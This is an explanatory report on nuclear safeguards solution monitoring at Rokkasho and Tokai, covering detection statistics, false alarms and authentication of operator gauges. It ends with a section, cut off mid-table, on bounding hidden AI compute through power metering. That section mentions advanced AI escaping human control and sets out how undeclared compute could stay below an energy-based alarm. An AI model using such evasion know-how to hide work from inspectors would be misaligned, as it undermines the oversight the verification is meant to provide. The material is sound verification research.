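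To capture this, statisticians use a distance that accounts for the correlation, ρ. If v and m are the volume and mass differences, each divided by its own σ, the distance d is given by:

d² = (v² − 2ρvm + m²) / (1 − ρ²)

The ordinary transfer has a distance of about 1 and the strange one a distance of about 6.3.

Crosier's multivariate CUSUM, a leading candidate for monitoring tanks, applies the same idea to a running total. The total is now a pair of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow on a graph of volume against mass. After each event, the software adds the new differences to the pair, then shortens the arrow by a fixed allowance, or resets it to zero if it is shorter than the allowance. It raises an alarm when the arrow's length, measured with the formula above, passes a threshold.

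The method can use more than two variables. The Los Alamos study *Multivariate diagnostics and anomaly detection for nuclear safeguards* ran multivariate tests on three simulated tanks, using volume, density and the concentrations of uranium, plutonium and nitric acid. Dip tubes provide only volume and density.

### Evaporation in Tokai's storage tanks

An idle tank can lose volume through evaporation even when no one has removed any solution. JAEA's *Continuous Monitoring of Nuclear Material* shows this in three of the plutonium storage tanks at Tokai. With no transfers under way, the liquid level gradually fell while the density rose, because evaporation removed water but not plutonium.

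Removing solution has a different effect. Suppose a tank holds 1,000 litres with a density of 1.3 kg per litre. If 10 litres of water evaporate, the tank loses 10 kg and the density of the remaining solution rises by about 0.2%. If 10 litres of solution leave, the tank loses 13 kg and the density stays the same. When both happen, inspectors can estimate the amount of solution removed from the total changes:

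litres removed = (kilograms lost − litres lost) / 0.3

The 0.3 is the difference in density between the solution and water. Here the tank has lost 23 kg and 20 litres, so the formula gives 10 litres. A 1 kg error in the mass change shifts the answer by more than 3 litres, because the error is also divided by 0.3. For a dilute solution with a density of 1.05, the same error would shift it by 20 litres, so the method suits concentrated plutonium solution much better than dilute streams.

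JAEA tested this kind of analysis by subtracting simulated removals from real tank data. The analysis allowed for evaporation and accurately determined how much had been removed. This was a fairly favourable test, since the solution was standing still in the tanks and the rest of the data was real. The analysis also needs a density reading, which three of Tokai's other storage tanks lacked. Burr and colleagues, who describe 348 days of Tokai readings from 2006 and 2007, suggest assuming a constant density for those tanks or estimating it from samples.

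### What a more realistic simulation found

Early simulations included only measurement errors and left out several other effects, such as evaporation. In 2012, researchers added these effects to simulated data from four connected tanks: the input accountability tank, two buffer tanks, and a control tank that ships solution continuously.

The researchers used a program from the University of Glasgow that tracks uranium, plutonium, nitric acid, water and everything else in five-minute steps. By itself, the program makes every tank cycle identical, so they added random and systematic measurement errors, evaporation and condensation during waits, and carryover, which is liquid that a transfer leaves in the pump and pipes or picks up from them. Carryover typically added or removed about 1% of a batch. They added another 2% of random variation because real transfers vary by more than measurement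 error can explain. They then converted the data to one-minute readings and used software to mark the start and end of each event, so marking errors also affected the results.

The simulation covered 1,000 batches. The transfer differences had a standard deviation of 7% of the batch for transfers from the input tank to the first buffer tank, and 11% for transfers from the second buffer tank to the control tank. A rough calculation that ignores marking errors gives only about 3%. Marking is especially hard at the control tank because of its continuous outflow, which also varied by 1% in the simulation. In waiting tanks, where most errors cancel, volume changes had a standard deviation of only about 2%.

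The researchers offered these percentages as illustrations, but they are close to the roughly 10% found for transfers in real plants. The researchers chose some of their assumptions to match real data, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The errors in real transfers were about 5 to 10 times as large as expected from international targets and tank calibrations.

In the earlier example of a suspicious evening transfer, about 39 litres out of 1,000, or 3.9%, failed to arrive. With a σ of 7%, chance alone would produce a shortfall at least that large in almost three transfers out of ten.

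The effect is also large for a significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg. The table is based on the illustrative input batch of 50 kg of plutonium, a 5% chance of a false alarm over 30 events, and independent, normally distributed errors. For the slow loss, the test is applied to the total difference over all 30 events.

| Kind of event | σ per event | Chance of detecting 8 kg lost in one event | Chance of detecting 8 kg lost over 30 events |
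|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2%, or 1 kg | Nearly 100% | 43% |
| Transfer between batch tanks | 7%, or 3.5 kg | 26% | 11% |
| Transfer to a continuously shipping tank | 11%, or 5.5 kg | 7% | 8% |

The percentages in the bottom row are barely above the false-alarm rate. Those in the middle row are probably slightly too low for slow losses, because liquid that stays in a pipe after one transfer often arrives with the next, and the two differences then cancel in the total.

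The 2012 researchers did not calculate these figures. They applied Crosier's CUSUM to losses that continued for 30 events, with between one-twentieth of σ and a full σ lost in each event. For the 7% transfer, that means a total loss of about 5 to 105 kg, so 8 kg is near the bottom of their range. They found that the probability of detecting a loss was considerably lower for tanks with continuous flow than for tanks that work in batches.

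### The earlier estimates look too optimistic

*Enhanced safeguards via solution monitoring* makes the most hopeful claim for the method, that it could cut the σ of the annual plutonium balance to about 4 kg. These results make that claim hard to accept. The method depends on measuring the bias between two tanks. In the earlier illustration, 20 loss-free transfers were enough to measure that bias to within 0.45 litres.

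If the scatter were 7%, or 70 litres per transfer instead of 2, the bias would be uncertain by about 16 litres after the same 20 transfers. Matching the original precision would take roughly 24,000 transfers, or about 150 years at 160 transfers a year. Perfect event marking might reduce the scatter to 3%, but matching that precision would still take nearly 30 years. The 2012 results therefore suggest that ordinary variation between transfers would make the method ineffective in many tanks.

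Cipiti and Shoman were also optimistic, arguing in 2018 that a balance of solution mass can often detect a direct loss quickly, whether sudden or slow, because good instruments can measure that mass to about 0.1%. This seems right for a sudden loss from a waiting tank. For transfers, however, the 0.1% covers only the instrument's error, and most of the error comes from the pipes, the pump and the timing.

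Better software could recover some of the lost sensitivity. The 2012 paper suggested using past data to correct biases. An inspector can also often improve a poorly placed mark by looking at the graph. The accounts rely on careful measurements at accountability tanks, so a 7% scatter in routine transfers doesn't mean the plutonium balance is wrong by 7%.

### Learning what is normal for each tank

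So far, the calculations have assumed that errors follow a normal distribution. Carryover can give them a different shape. If a pipe usually either keeps some solution or gives some up, the transfer differences cluster around two values, one on each side of zero. The 2012 simulation showed how often thresholds based on a normal distribution would really be exceeded when nothing was missing:

| Kind of event | Threshold meant to give 1% false alarms | Threshold meant to give 0.1% |
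|---|---|---|
| Transfer, input tank to buffer tank | 0.1% | Less than 0.01% |
| Transfer, buffer tank to control tank | 1% | 0.2% |
| Wait, input tank | 3% | 0.4% |
| Wait, buffer tank | 2% | 0.5% |

For the first transfer, the threshold is higher than it needs to be, so inspectors would miss some losses they could have caught. For the waits, the same threshold produces two to five times as many false alarms as intended. The researchers found no consistent pattern that would let inspectors correct every tank in the same way. They concluded it was safer to study each tank and pair of tanks separately, although a normal distribution might work as a rough approximation.

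The researchers recommended estimating the distribution from about 100 events or more for each tank or pair. When they used only 30 waits, the calculated alarm probabilities were noticeably off, but with 100 waits the results were close to those from 1,000.

Rokkasho may need years of operation to reach that number for some vessels. At 50 kg of plutonium per batch, the 70 tonnes of fuel planned for the second half of fiscal 2027 would fill the illustrative input tank only about 14 times, and even 400 tonnes a year would fill it only about 80 times a year. Data from the commissioning tests could help if the plant still behaves as it did then.

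The researchers also examined real data from Savannah River, a US government nuclear site. Burr and colleagues say the record contains hourly levels and densities, but not temperatures, for nine uranium storage tanks from May 2005 to April 2007. In one tank, the volume hardly changed during the first ten or so waits in 2005, but changed more during later ones. The rates of change also had a small second cluster. A threshold based only on those first waits would have been far too tight.

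For two tanks, with 129 and 208 recorded waits, detection estimates based on a normal distribution made the test look more sensitive than it was. Estimates based on the actual pattern of mass and volume changes showed lower sensitivity.

### The cost of watching ninety tanks

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one test can be unworkable for a whole plant. Suppose each of 90 vessels at Rokkasho completes one wait and one transfer a day. The software then runs 180 tests a day, or about 66,000 a year. At a 5% false-alarm rate, inspectors would have to investigate an average of nine false alarms a day.

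Limiting false alarms to one a year would require a threshold of about 4.2σ, compared with 1.65σ for a 5% false alarm rate. The smallest loss detectable with 95% probability would then rise from 3.3σ to 5.8σ. For the waiting input tank, that is a rise from about 3.3 kg to 5.8 kg of plutonium, which is still less than a significant quantity. For the transfer with a 7% scatter, it is a rise from about 12 kg to 20 kg.

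Such a high threshold also depends on how often extremely rare errors occur. A hundred past events are enough to estimate the usual scatter, but they provide very little information about an error that should occur once in 66,000 tests.

Even adding a single test has a cost, as Burr and colleagues show with a loss of 8 kg over 30 days at a model plant that processes 800 tonnes a year. The plutonium balance has a σ of 8 kg over that period, so with a 5% false-alarm rate it has a 25.8% chance of detecting the loss. A flow meter with an error of 1% has a σ of 12 kg and a 16.5% chance. If an alarm from either test counts, and the tests are independent, the combined chance is:

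1 − (1 − 0.258) × (1 − 0.165) = 0.380

But the chance of a false alarm also rose, to 9.75%. Tightening both thresholds to bring it back to 5% reduced the combined detection probability to 25.4%, slightly worse than using the balance alone. The extra test helped when the flow meter was more accurate, with a combined probability of 39% at a meter error of 0.5% and 80% at an error of 0.25%.

The poor result with the 1% meter comes partly from the alarm rule. If inspectors combined the two measurements into one estimate of the loss, giving more weight to the better measurement, the probability of detecting the loss would be about 33% with the same 5% false-alarm rate. This works only if both measurements would show the same loss, so the combined estimate has to be designed for a particular kind of loss. A plant-wide system has to detect many kinds at once, and in 2012 Burr and colleagues were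 still working out the false-alarm rate for such a system.

### What happens after an alarm

To reduce false alarms, Cipiti and Shoman propose a machine-learning program that learns the range of normal data and raises an alarm only after several abnormal results in a row. If a normal result had a 1% chance of looking abnormal, and the results were independent, three in a row would look abnormal by chance only once in a million times. However, errors in tank measurements are often not independent. A partly blocked dip tube can give wrong readings for hours, so it could easily set off a false alarm, while a brief real loss might be missed.

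Inspectors therefore still need to find out what caused each alarm. The 2012 researchers wanted the CUSUM to raise an alarm when an instrument failed, because a failed instrument can hide a loss. The inspector would then identify the fault, close the alarm and store a record that the IAEA could consult. The researchers suggested not requiring a separate report for harmless faults like this, so that the agency wouldn't be overloaded. They also wanted the software to ignore the usual disturbance from stirring but still check the tank's mass and volume across the whole wait, in case solution left the tank during stirring.

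False alarms also affect relations with the operator. Allied-General Nuclear Services tested a monitoring system at its plant in Barnwell, South Carolina, in the early 1980s. It found that operators were reluctant to share process data because they feared inspectors would misread it and raise false alarms, while inspectors distrusted data from ordinary process instruments. The company addressed both concerns by regularly comparing those instruments with samples and more precise measurements, and letting both sides see the results. Its staff thought the comparisons also helped them run the plant.

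### Unusual operation of the dissolver and extraction cycle

Some losses would show up more clearly in how a process runs than in the amount of solution in a tank. The accounts are particularly weak at the dissolver because they start from reactor calculations with an uncertainty of 5–10%. Frey and colleagues concluded that losing 8 kg there over 90 working days would require relatively large changes in operating conditions, which existing instruments could easily observe. They had not yet worked out the total uncertainty or how inspectors could be sure the readings were genuine.

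Burr and colleagues also describe a program that looked for a pattern of unusual signals around the dissolver. In simulations, it had a high probability of detecting a loss that the material balance would probably miss. The program's uncertainty also grew more slowly than the material balance's as the plant processed more batches. But the developers had designed it for that specific loss, and it treated parts of the plant as independent when they are not. A material balance is less sensitive, but it does not require anyone to anticipate how a loss might happen.

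For the first plutonium extraction cycle, Bakel, Burr and colleagues (2012), in *Safeguarding the next generation reprocessing plants*, found that a loss too small to show clearly on a commercial flow meter could be easy to see in a tank's level, because the tank accumulates the difference between what enters and what leaves. An imbalance of 0.2 litres a minute is smaller than the error of a meter that reads 60 litres a minute to within 1%, but after ten hours it changes the tank's volume by 120 litres.

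Bakel and colleagues conclude that inspectors could effectively safeguard this cycle by monitoring one tank level and one flow rate. That conclusion seems too strong because it rests on a few scenarios, which they chose to demonstrate process monitoring and did not claim were the most likely.

### Real removals at Barnwell

Nearly all of these detection estimates come from simulations or from hypothetical losses added to real data. The Barnwell tests are a rare exception because operators actually removed material. The plant never began commercial reprocessing, and the tests used natural uranium in place of plutonium. During seven week-long runs in 1980 and 1981, the system estimated the inventory every hour. Over those runs, operators made 22 sudden removals of a few hundred grams to 5 kg and seven slower removals of 5 to 10 kg.

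Allied-General reported that virtually all of the removals could be detected in the data. A formal test on one storage tank was less sensitive. *Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant* (Cobb, Dayem and Baker, 1981) analysed five sudden removals from that tank. The removals of 5.2 and 2.6 kg raised alarms, but those of 1.2, 0.65 and 0.26 kg were not statistically significant. The two results are compatible because people who know about a small removal can see it on a graph even when it is too small to raise an automatic alarm.

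In another run, the cumulative sum rose three times. Two rises came from test removals, and the third came from uranium that had gone into the waste without being measured. Cobb and colleagues correctly detected missing material in all three cases, but they could not tell from the statistics which losses were deliberate.

The last test was closer to a real investigation. The operators could remove at least 8 kg over 80 hours in any way they liked, and the monitoring team had to find out what had happened. At first, 16.4 kg seemed to be missing. The team attributed 2.4 kg of this to waste, leaving 14 kg. The team estimated from the steady rise in the cumulative sum that material was leaving at about 100 g an hour, or 8 kg in total.

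The team then examined each part of the process separately. In one part, about 200 g an hour appeared to be missing, but earlier data suggested that roughly half of this was measurement bias. The team accused the operators of removing 8 to 14 kg from that part. The operators confirmed the location and said they had taken 9.1 kg. The team's one mistake was inferring that about 2 kg had been put back.

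The result was impressive for ordinary process instruments, but the investigators seem to have known which 80 hours to examine and that at least 8 kg would be missing. Inspectors at a working plant would have to search months of data without knowing whether anything was missing. The test is therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms the same methods would produce in normal operation.

Researchers later hoped to test newer methods on the Barnwell data, the only openly available record they knew of with removals of known size, place and time. But the electronic files could no longer be recovered. Burr and colleagues report that a team reconstructed one run by tracing printed graphs point by point, but shipments and receipts disagreed, and it was hard to tell when the removals had happened. Ehinger, who had taken part in the original tests, could not explain the inconsistencies.

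## Can inspectors trust readings from the operator's own instruments?

Nearly all the detection probabilities in the previous section assume honest readings. An operator looking for a leak or a dishonest employee can rely on those figures, but inspectors can't, because the operator they are checking owns most of the instruments. The 2012 researchers said that their four-tank simulation estimates the operator's chance of detecting a loss, and that the inspectors' chance could be lower because they don't have independent measurements of every tank.

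Trustworthy data matter most for the losses that tank monitoring detects best. If 8 kg of plutonium leaves the waiting input tank all at once, genuine readings are almost certain to raise an alarm. If a false record hides the loss completely, inspectors can catch it only by noticing that the record is false. If they have a 60% chance of noticing (an invented figure), their chance of detecting the diversion is about 60%. For a slow loss during transfers, genuine readings would raise an alarm only about 11% of the time, so a diverter would have little reason to falsify them.

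Safeguards specialists address this problem through authentication. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) defines this as the whole process of verifying that a system is secure and that its data accurately reflect conditions in the plant. The IAEA assumes that its adversary is the operator, supported by the host state. Before the agency approves equipment, its own experts or an outside party search the design for weaknesses.

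Authentication also protects honest operators. If inspectors find an error in unprotected data, they may not be able to tell a broken gauge from a deliberate change, and an innocent operator could come under suspicion.

### Who owns the gauge, and who gets the data

Rokkasho's two groups of instruments differ in how much belongs to the operator:

| | SMMS-1 (key vessels) | SMMS-2 (other vessels) |
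|---|---|---|
| Dip tubes | Operator's | Operator's |
| Pressure gauge | Separate from the operator's | Operator's |
| What reaches the inspectors' equipment | Air pressure from the tubes | A copy of the gauge's electronic signal |
| Who uses the data | IAEA and Japanese state | IAEA, Japanese state and operator |

With SMMS-1, inspectors have to trust the tubes and the air flowing through them. With SMMS-2, they also have to trust the operator's gauge and the wiring up to the point where the signal splits.

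The IAEA may own the SMMS-1 gauges and share their use with the Japanese state, whose own inspectors check the same operator and need the same measurements. Plenteda and colleagues, writing for the IAEA, call the gauges IAEA-owned. So do Loden and Gilligan (2013), in *Current and Proposed Process Monitoring at Uranium Conversion Facilities*, although they place the system at Tokai, with vessel numbers that match Rokkasho. Ehinger and Johnson, in their report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, list SMMS-1 as equipment that the IAEA and the Japanese state use jointly, which is compatible with IAEA ownership.

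"Independent" therefore means independent of the operator. Sharing equipment and data with the state needs its own precautions, because the IAEA's assumed adversary includes the state. Johnson and Ehinger want assurance that a state could not use its knowledge of the equipment and data to help an operator get around the IAEA's checks. As one such precaution, the 1999 system at Tokai required a two-part password to change the stored data or access the program's source code, according to Satoh and colleagues. The state held one part and the IAEA held the other.

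### Protecting the path from tank to computer

The first layer of protection is physical. Inspectors put gauges, computers and cables carrying raw data inside sealed cabinets and pipes, called tamper-indicating enclosures and conduits. These are meant to leave evidence of tampering, even if they cannot prevent it. Inspectors must then examine the surfaces and seals, partly at random. Tolk and colleagues note that this can require escorted visits to hard-to-reach places, sometimes with scaffolding.

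At Tokai, opening a cabinet door triggered an alarm and was recorded. Optical fibres, which are hard to cut and rejoin, linked the cabinets, and the system checked them for breaks. Installing the fibres took several days, so the IAEA needed to know that nobody had touched them overnight. Engineers sent a steady light through each finished fibre to a sensor and recorder under IAEA seal. The recorded brightness stayed constant until the system started up and began monitoring the fibres.

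The second layer is cryptographic. The equipment uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from each reading. If anyone later changes a digit, the signature no longer matches. Signed data can travel through ordinary cables, and Tolk and colleagues mention at least one installation that sends and stores its data on the host country's own network and computers. The equipment also encrypts confidential data.

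A signature protects data only after it is added, so engineers try to sign the data as close to the sensor as possible. This also leaves less cable to enclose and inspect. *Verifiable Process Monitoring Through Enhanced Data Authentication* (2010) describes the Enhanced Data Authentication System, a device that copies the data passing between the operator's instrument and control computer, adds the time and source, and signs the copy without disturbing the operator's process. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) reports a field test of the device at Springfields, a British nuclear fuel plant.

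Even a perfect signature cannot show that the gauge measured the tank correctly. For example, signing the false pressure readings from Rokkasho's sheathed dip tubes would not have corrected them. Inspectors therefore also need to test the measurement itself. The air-flow instruments on Rokkasho's two accountability tanks help them do this.

For other tanks, inspectors can bring a portable gauge. Tokai's precision gauges had test ports where the IAEA could connect its own reference gauge alongside the installed one. Inspectors compared the reference gauge's reading with the value that reached the central computer, so the test also covered the communication line. At Rokkasho, the IAEA picks SMMS-2 instruments at random and checks them with equipment it controls (Suzuki and Burr, 2009, *Self-Authentication of Solution Monitoring Data for Large Reprocessing Facilities*).

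Inspectors can also visit at short notice to watch an operation, take a measurement or request a sample. A sample provides information that the pressure readings cannot, but at Rokkasho it comes through the operator's own sampling system, so the IAEA had to authenticate that too. The plant has 23 sampling benches, each serving up to 24 vessels. Air pushes the samples through pipes in small containers called jugs, at 20 metres a second. Detectors under the inspectors' control track each jug carrying an inspection sample from the loading machine to the bench and on to the shared laboratory, and record how long the trip takes. The authentication system also checks that each sampling point still connects to the bench that the operator declared.

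### Why neighbouring tanks make lying harder

The need for consistency, which made Karlsruhe's paper charts laborious to falsify, also protects electronic data. Suzuki and Burr call this self-authentication.

Imagine four tanks in a row, with authenticated gauges on tanks 1 and 4 but not on tanks 2 and 3. Tank 1 ships 1,000 litres through the middle tanks, but only 840 litres reach tank 4. At 50 g of plutonium per litre, the missing 160 litres contain 8 kg. Once the middle tanks are empty, false records from them could change where the loss appears to occur, but they could not hide it, because the trusted gauges on tanks 1 and 4 would still show the 160-litre difference.

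The times in a false record also have to match from tank to tank. If tank 2 appears to empty at 02:00, tank 3 should begin to fill at about the same time. Loden and Gilligan argue that an operator would also find it very difficult to fake a combination of flow rates, temperatures, pressures, acidity, levels and weights. They were writing about uranium conversion plants, but the argument seems just as reasonable for tanks of plutonium solution.

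Random checks are more effective when instruments' readings must agree, because falsifying one instrument can require falsifying others. Suppose inspectors test 8 of the 80 SMMS-2 instruments each month, chosen at random. If one instrument gives false readings all year, and a test always reveals it, inspectors have about a 72% chance of catching it that year. If two instruments have to be false for the record to agree, the chance of catching at least one is 92%. With four, it is more than 99%. The testing rate is invented, but the example shows why cross-checks and portable gauges work better together than alone.

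Suzuki and Burr tested the idea on a simulated row of four tanks. When solution flowed continuously, a withdrawal from tank 2 produced abnormal volumes in tanks 2 and 3 but no clear change in tank 4, the authenticated tank downstream. They concluded that this kind of comparison becomes less reliable with more unauthenticated tanks in a row.

The results were better when tanks moved solution in batches. In the simulation, all four kinds of sudden diversion from tank 2 produced a visible shortfall in tank 4. Small falsifications that lasted all year were hard to distinguish from calibration errors, which also build up from batch to batch.

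Even the result for sudden losses may be too optimistic. It allowed for random errors in the volume measurements, but the 2012 simulation later showed a scatter of 7% for one transfer between batch tanks. If the comparison between tanks 1 and 4 had the same scatter, σ would be 70 litres, and a threshold of 3σ would catch a loss of 160 litres only about a quarter of the time. Cross-checks are also subject to all the problems of pipes, pumps and event marking, so they are a poor replacement for secure instruments, though useful in addition to them.

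Suzuki and Burr also modelled deterrence as a game in which the inspector's gain is the operator's loss. Both sides concentrated more on the unauthenticated tank than on the authenticated one. Making the operator more worried about getting caught did not reduce falsification at the unauthenticated tank. These results depended on payoffs that Suzuki and Burr had assumed, and they said the deterrent effect needed more study. It is therefore unclear how much authenticated tanks help protect a neighbouring unauthenticated one.

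### The operator has to answer first

Comparing a declaration with the inspectors' data is most useful if the operator prepares the declaration without seeing those data. Suppose the operator measures 2,980 litres in a key tank and the inspectors' gauge shows 3,000. The 20-litre difference might reveal a calibration error, a blocked tube or something worse. But even an honest operator that saw the inspectors' figure first might decide that its own gauge was wrong and declare 3,000 litres. The two figures would then agree, and nobody would investigate the difference.

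Under IAEA policy, neither the operator nor the state should normally receive the agency's verification data until the agency has the declaration. Tolk and colleagues say that operators may have to wait for some data from shared equipment, and that sharing may be unsuitable if the delay causes operators serious problems.

Tokai's 1999 system, by contrast, continuously sent the latest readings to the operator's computer, at least during its trial, and the computer could display them as graphs. The operator could copy the data but not change them. This did not ensure that the operator's declaration was independent of the readings.

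The rule is only partly effective for SMMS-2, because the signal comes from the operator's own gauge and the operator already sees it. If the declaration and the inspectors' record both use that gauge, their agreement shows mainly that the operator copied its figures correctly. Independent evidence has to come from neighbouring tanks, samples and portable gauges.

### Whether sharing saves money

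If inspectors share the operator's instruments, they don't need a second set, which would require maintenance as well as the money and space that concerned Rokkasho's advisory forum. Johnson and Ehinger think the IAEA could not afford to equip a large commercial plant alone. Sharing equipment can also reduce the radiation dose to inspectors and technicians. Finch and colleagues add that the standard safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

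But adding authentication late also proved expensive at Rokkasho. Tolk and colleagues describe a similar mistake at an unnamed plant, where long cables carried raw sensor data to the electronics that digitised it. The builders had not put the cables in protective conduit, so workers had to install several hundred metres of it in the finished plant. They also had to add sealed junction boxes, because cables can be pulled only through limited lengths of conduit. Placing the electronics nearer the sensors would have avoided much of this work, and designers of trusted sensors for AI hardware could do so from the start.

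Authentication also makes a shared instrument harder to maintain. Once the IAEA has sealed it, the operator cannot open it without an inspector present. IAEA staff have to maintain its security-critical parts, so an operator that agreed to share the instrument to save effort could end up waiting for them to repair it. Software changes need the agency's approval and possibly another security review.

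At Rokkasho, inspectors planned to share the operator's system for measuring plutonium in waste drums. They dropped the plan because they could not justify the cost of authenticating the system, and they now check randomly chosen drums with a portable gamma-ray detector instead.

Ehinger and Johnson came to favour separate systems for the operator, the state and the IAEA "wherever possible". They thought equipment owned and controlled by the IAEA might have been cheaper in the end. A year later they wrote, more mildly, that independent systems "may be a better choice when possible". They give no cost figures for either option, so it is hard to judge how much money Rokkasho could have saved. Their argument is strongest for new plants, where engineers can reserve space for separate instruments and run protected cables before the cells are sealed.

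Ehinger and Johnson accept that some sharing will remain unavoidable. In 2012, Burr and colleagues listed technical problems that still needed more work, including how to authenticate data from operators' systems and how inspectors could reach independent conclusions from shared data. Finch and colleagues suggested starting with simpler cases, such as the cranes that will move spent fuel at plants preparing it for burial. The cranes' data on weights and movements would be unlikely to be commercially sensitive.

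## Can the electricity an AI cluster uses limit how much hidden computing it could do?

An AI cluster is a large group of accelerator chips linked so that they can work on one job. An accelerator chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Each calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, is called an operation. NVIDIA's A100, an accelerator from 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format common in AI.

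The chips mainly do training, which adjusts an AI model's parameters, and inference, which runs a finished model to produce outputs. Utilization, the share of a chip's maximum number of operations that it performs, can be low for innocent reasons. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a chip sits idle whenever the ordinary processor that feeds it falls behind, and utilization and power readings are too coarse to identify this as the cause.

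More capable models have generally taken more computing to train, so governments have used the number of training operations as a rough guide to which models need attention. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. 10,000 A100s running at full speed would take about a year to perform that many.

An international agreement could set a similar threshold. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states might want such rules because advanced AI could escape human control or make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. But a state may refuse to follow them if it can't check that its rivals are doing the same. The paper proposes, among other checks, that inspectors confirm that samples of the declared work are genuine, then use power meters or similar sensors to see whether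 the declared work accounts for all the computing the cluster did.

A kind of material balance for computing would compare the metered energy with the declared work to find how much undeclared work could remain. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derived a formula for this in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and measured its inputs on A100s.

### From watts to operations

Their starting point is a simple model of a chip's power draw:

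power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power the chip draws no matter how much it computes, including leakage current and cooling. Energy per operation is usually given in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). At 1 picojoule per operation, an A100 running at 312 trillion operations a second would use 312 watts for computing. With 60 watts of overhead, the meter would read 372 watts.

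But if each operation took 2 picojoules, the same 372 watts would mean only 156 trillion operations a second. Inspectors with only a meter don't know the energy per operation or the exact overhead, so one reading fits many amounts of computing. Recording the power every second doesn't solve this, because both unknowns can change from one second to the next. Kimpson and colleagues therefore work with the total energy over the period. They think inspectors could learn more from the second-by-second record by modelling how quickly a real chip can change its power draw.

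The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them, and its supply voltage. On the A100, the format changed this energy by a factor of 13.5, the values by a factor of 1.9, and the storage location by only 4%. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't control the voltage, but estimated from device physics that it adds a factor of about 1.5.

*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) found that an A100's power varied by up to 67% when it did the same calculation on different numbers. Energy use also depends on the software method. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compares two ways of multiplying the same matrices on a newer chip, the GB200. The standard method drew less power but took more than twice as long, so the alternative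 was about 40% more energy-efficient for large matrices.

Even when a chip runs a model as fast as it can, it may draw much less than its rated power. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran several image-recognition models on NVIDIA's B300 at the fastest settings they found. The chip drew 95% of its rated power on one model and 36% on another, probably because it kept pausing between many small calculations. The older B200 drew 76% on that second model, so inspectors could not apply one chip's figures to another.

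### How much a reading leaves unexplained

Suppose a chip could perform 1,000 trillion operations during a check lasting a few seconds, and its operator declares 400 trillion. From earlier tests, inspectors know that this kind of work uses 1 to 2 joules per trillion operations, and that the overhead for the period is 200 to 300 joules. (These figures are invented, but they are close to those of an A100.)

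The declared work and the overhead would use 600 to 1,100 joules in total, so a reading above 1,100 would show that something else had run. A reading of exactly 1,100 could mean that both were at the top of their ranges, or that they used only 600 joules and undeclared work used the other 500. If undeclared work needs at least 1 joule per trillion operations, those 500 joules could have powered up to 500 trillion undeclared operations, which is more than the operator declared.

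The general formula for this energy limit is:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per operation + range of overhead) / lowest energy per hidden operation

In the example, that is (400 × 1 + 100) / 1 = 500 trillion. Each trillion declared operations adds a joule of uncertainty, because inspectors can't tell whether it used 1 joule or 2. The overhead adds another 100 joules. Dividing the unexplained joules by the least energy a hidden operation could need gives the most hidden operations they could have powered.

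Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. With 400 trillion of a possible 1,000 trillion operations declared, at most 600 trillion more could run in the same number format. The bound is whichever limit is lower:

| Declared operations (trillions) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound on hidden operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 200 | 300 | 800 | 300 |
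| 450 | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| 800 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |

The bound on hidden computing is highest when the declared work is between zero and the chip's full capacity, because a chip with no declared work has little unexplained energy and a fully used chip has no time for other work. Since the operator decides how much work to declare, inspectors can guarantee in advance only that hidden computing stays within the highest value of the bound, here 550 trillion operations, or 0.55 of the chip's capacity. A meter reading may lower that limit. If the meter showed 900 joules for the 400 trillion declared operations, at most 300 joules could have gone to undeclared work, enough for 300 trillion operations.

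### What the A100 measurements showed

Kimpson and colleagues measured the real ranges by having an A100 multiply matrices, the main arithmetic in AI models. They calculated the exact number of operations from the matrix sizes and divided the energy used by that number. They tested 60 combinations of number format, values and storage location. They also measured the idle chip in five conditions, and added known amounts of extra work to a fixed ten-second period to find how much energy each extra operation used.

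| Quantity | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Declared work in 16-bit format | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation |
| Overhead, including a 5% allowance for meter error | 60 to 101 watts |
| Cheapest extra operation (8-bit format) | 0.51 picojoules |

With these values, the bound peaks at 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity, when the declared work uses 42% of that capacity. The bound can exceed the declared capacity because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The declared work leaves the chip free 58% of the time, and in that time it could do 1.16 times as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period.

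This figure assumes inspectors can confirm the number format of the declared work. Across all formats, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25.

In other ways the bound is pessimistic. It combines the lowest overhead with the least energy-intensive declared and hidden work, although perhaps no real schedule could achieve all three at once. It also uses NVIDIA's published maximum speeds. With the speeds the chip reached in the tests, the bound is 0.91. If the hidden work has to use a 16-bit format, it is 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider that restriction reasonable when the worry is secret training of a frontier model, because they don't think 8-bit training would produce one.

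They also tested how much of this theoretical room could be used in practice. On another A100, they compared honest runs with runs that included undeclared work, and checked whether the total energy would have raised an alarm. The largest undeclared load that would not have raised one was 41% of the chip's capacity. In that run, the declared work took up about 22% of capacity, for which the formula gives a bound of 72%.

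The true maximum for this kind of check is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. The lower figure matters more for an agreement because it comes from work that actually ran. Even if the theoretical bound is much too high, a power meter and a format check can miss undeclared work equal to about two-fifths of what the chip can do.

### What it takes to reach 0.059

Inspectors who know more about the chip and its work can rule out more. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far the bound would fall as they added further conditions, each on top of the ones before:

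| Added condition | Bound, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
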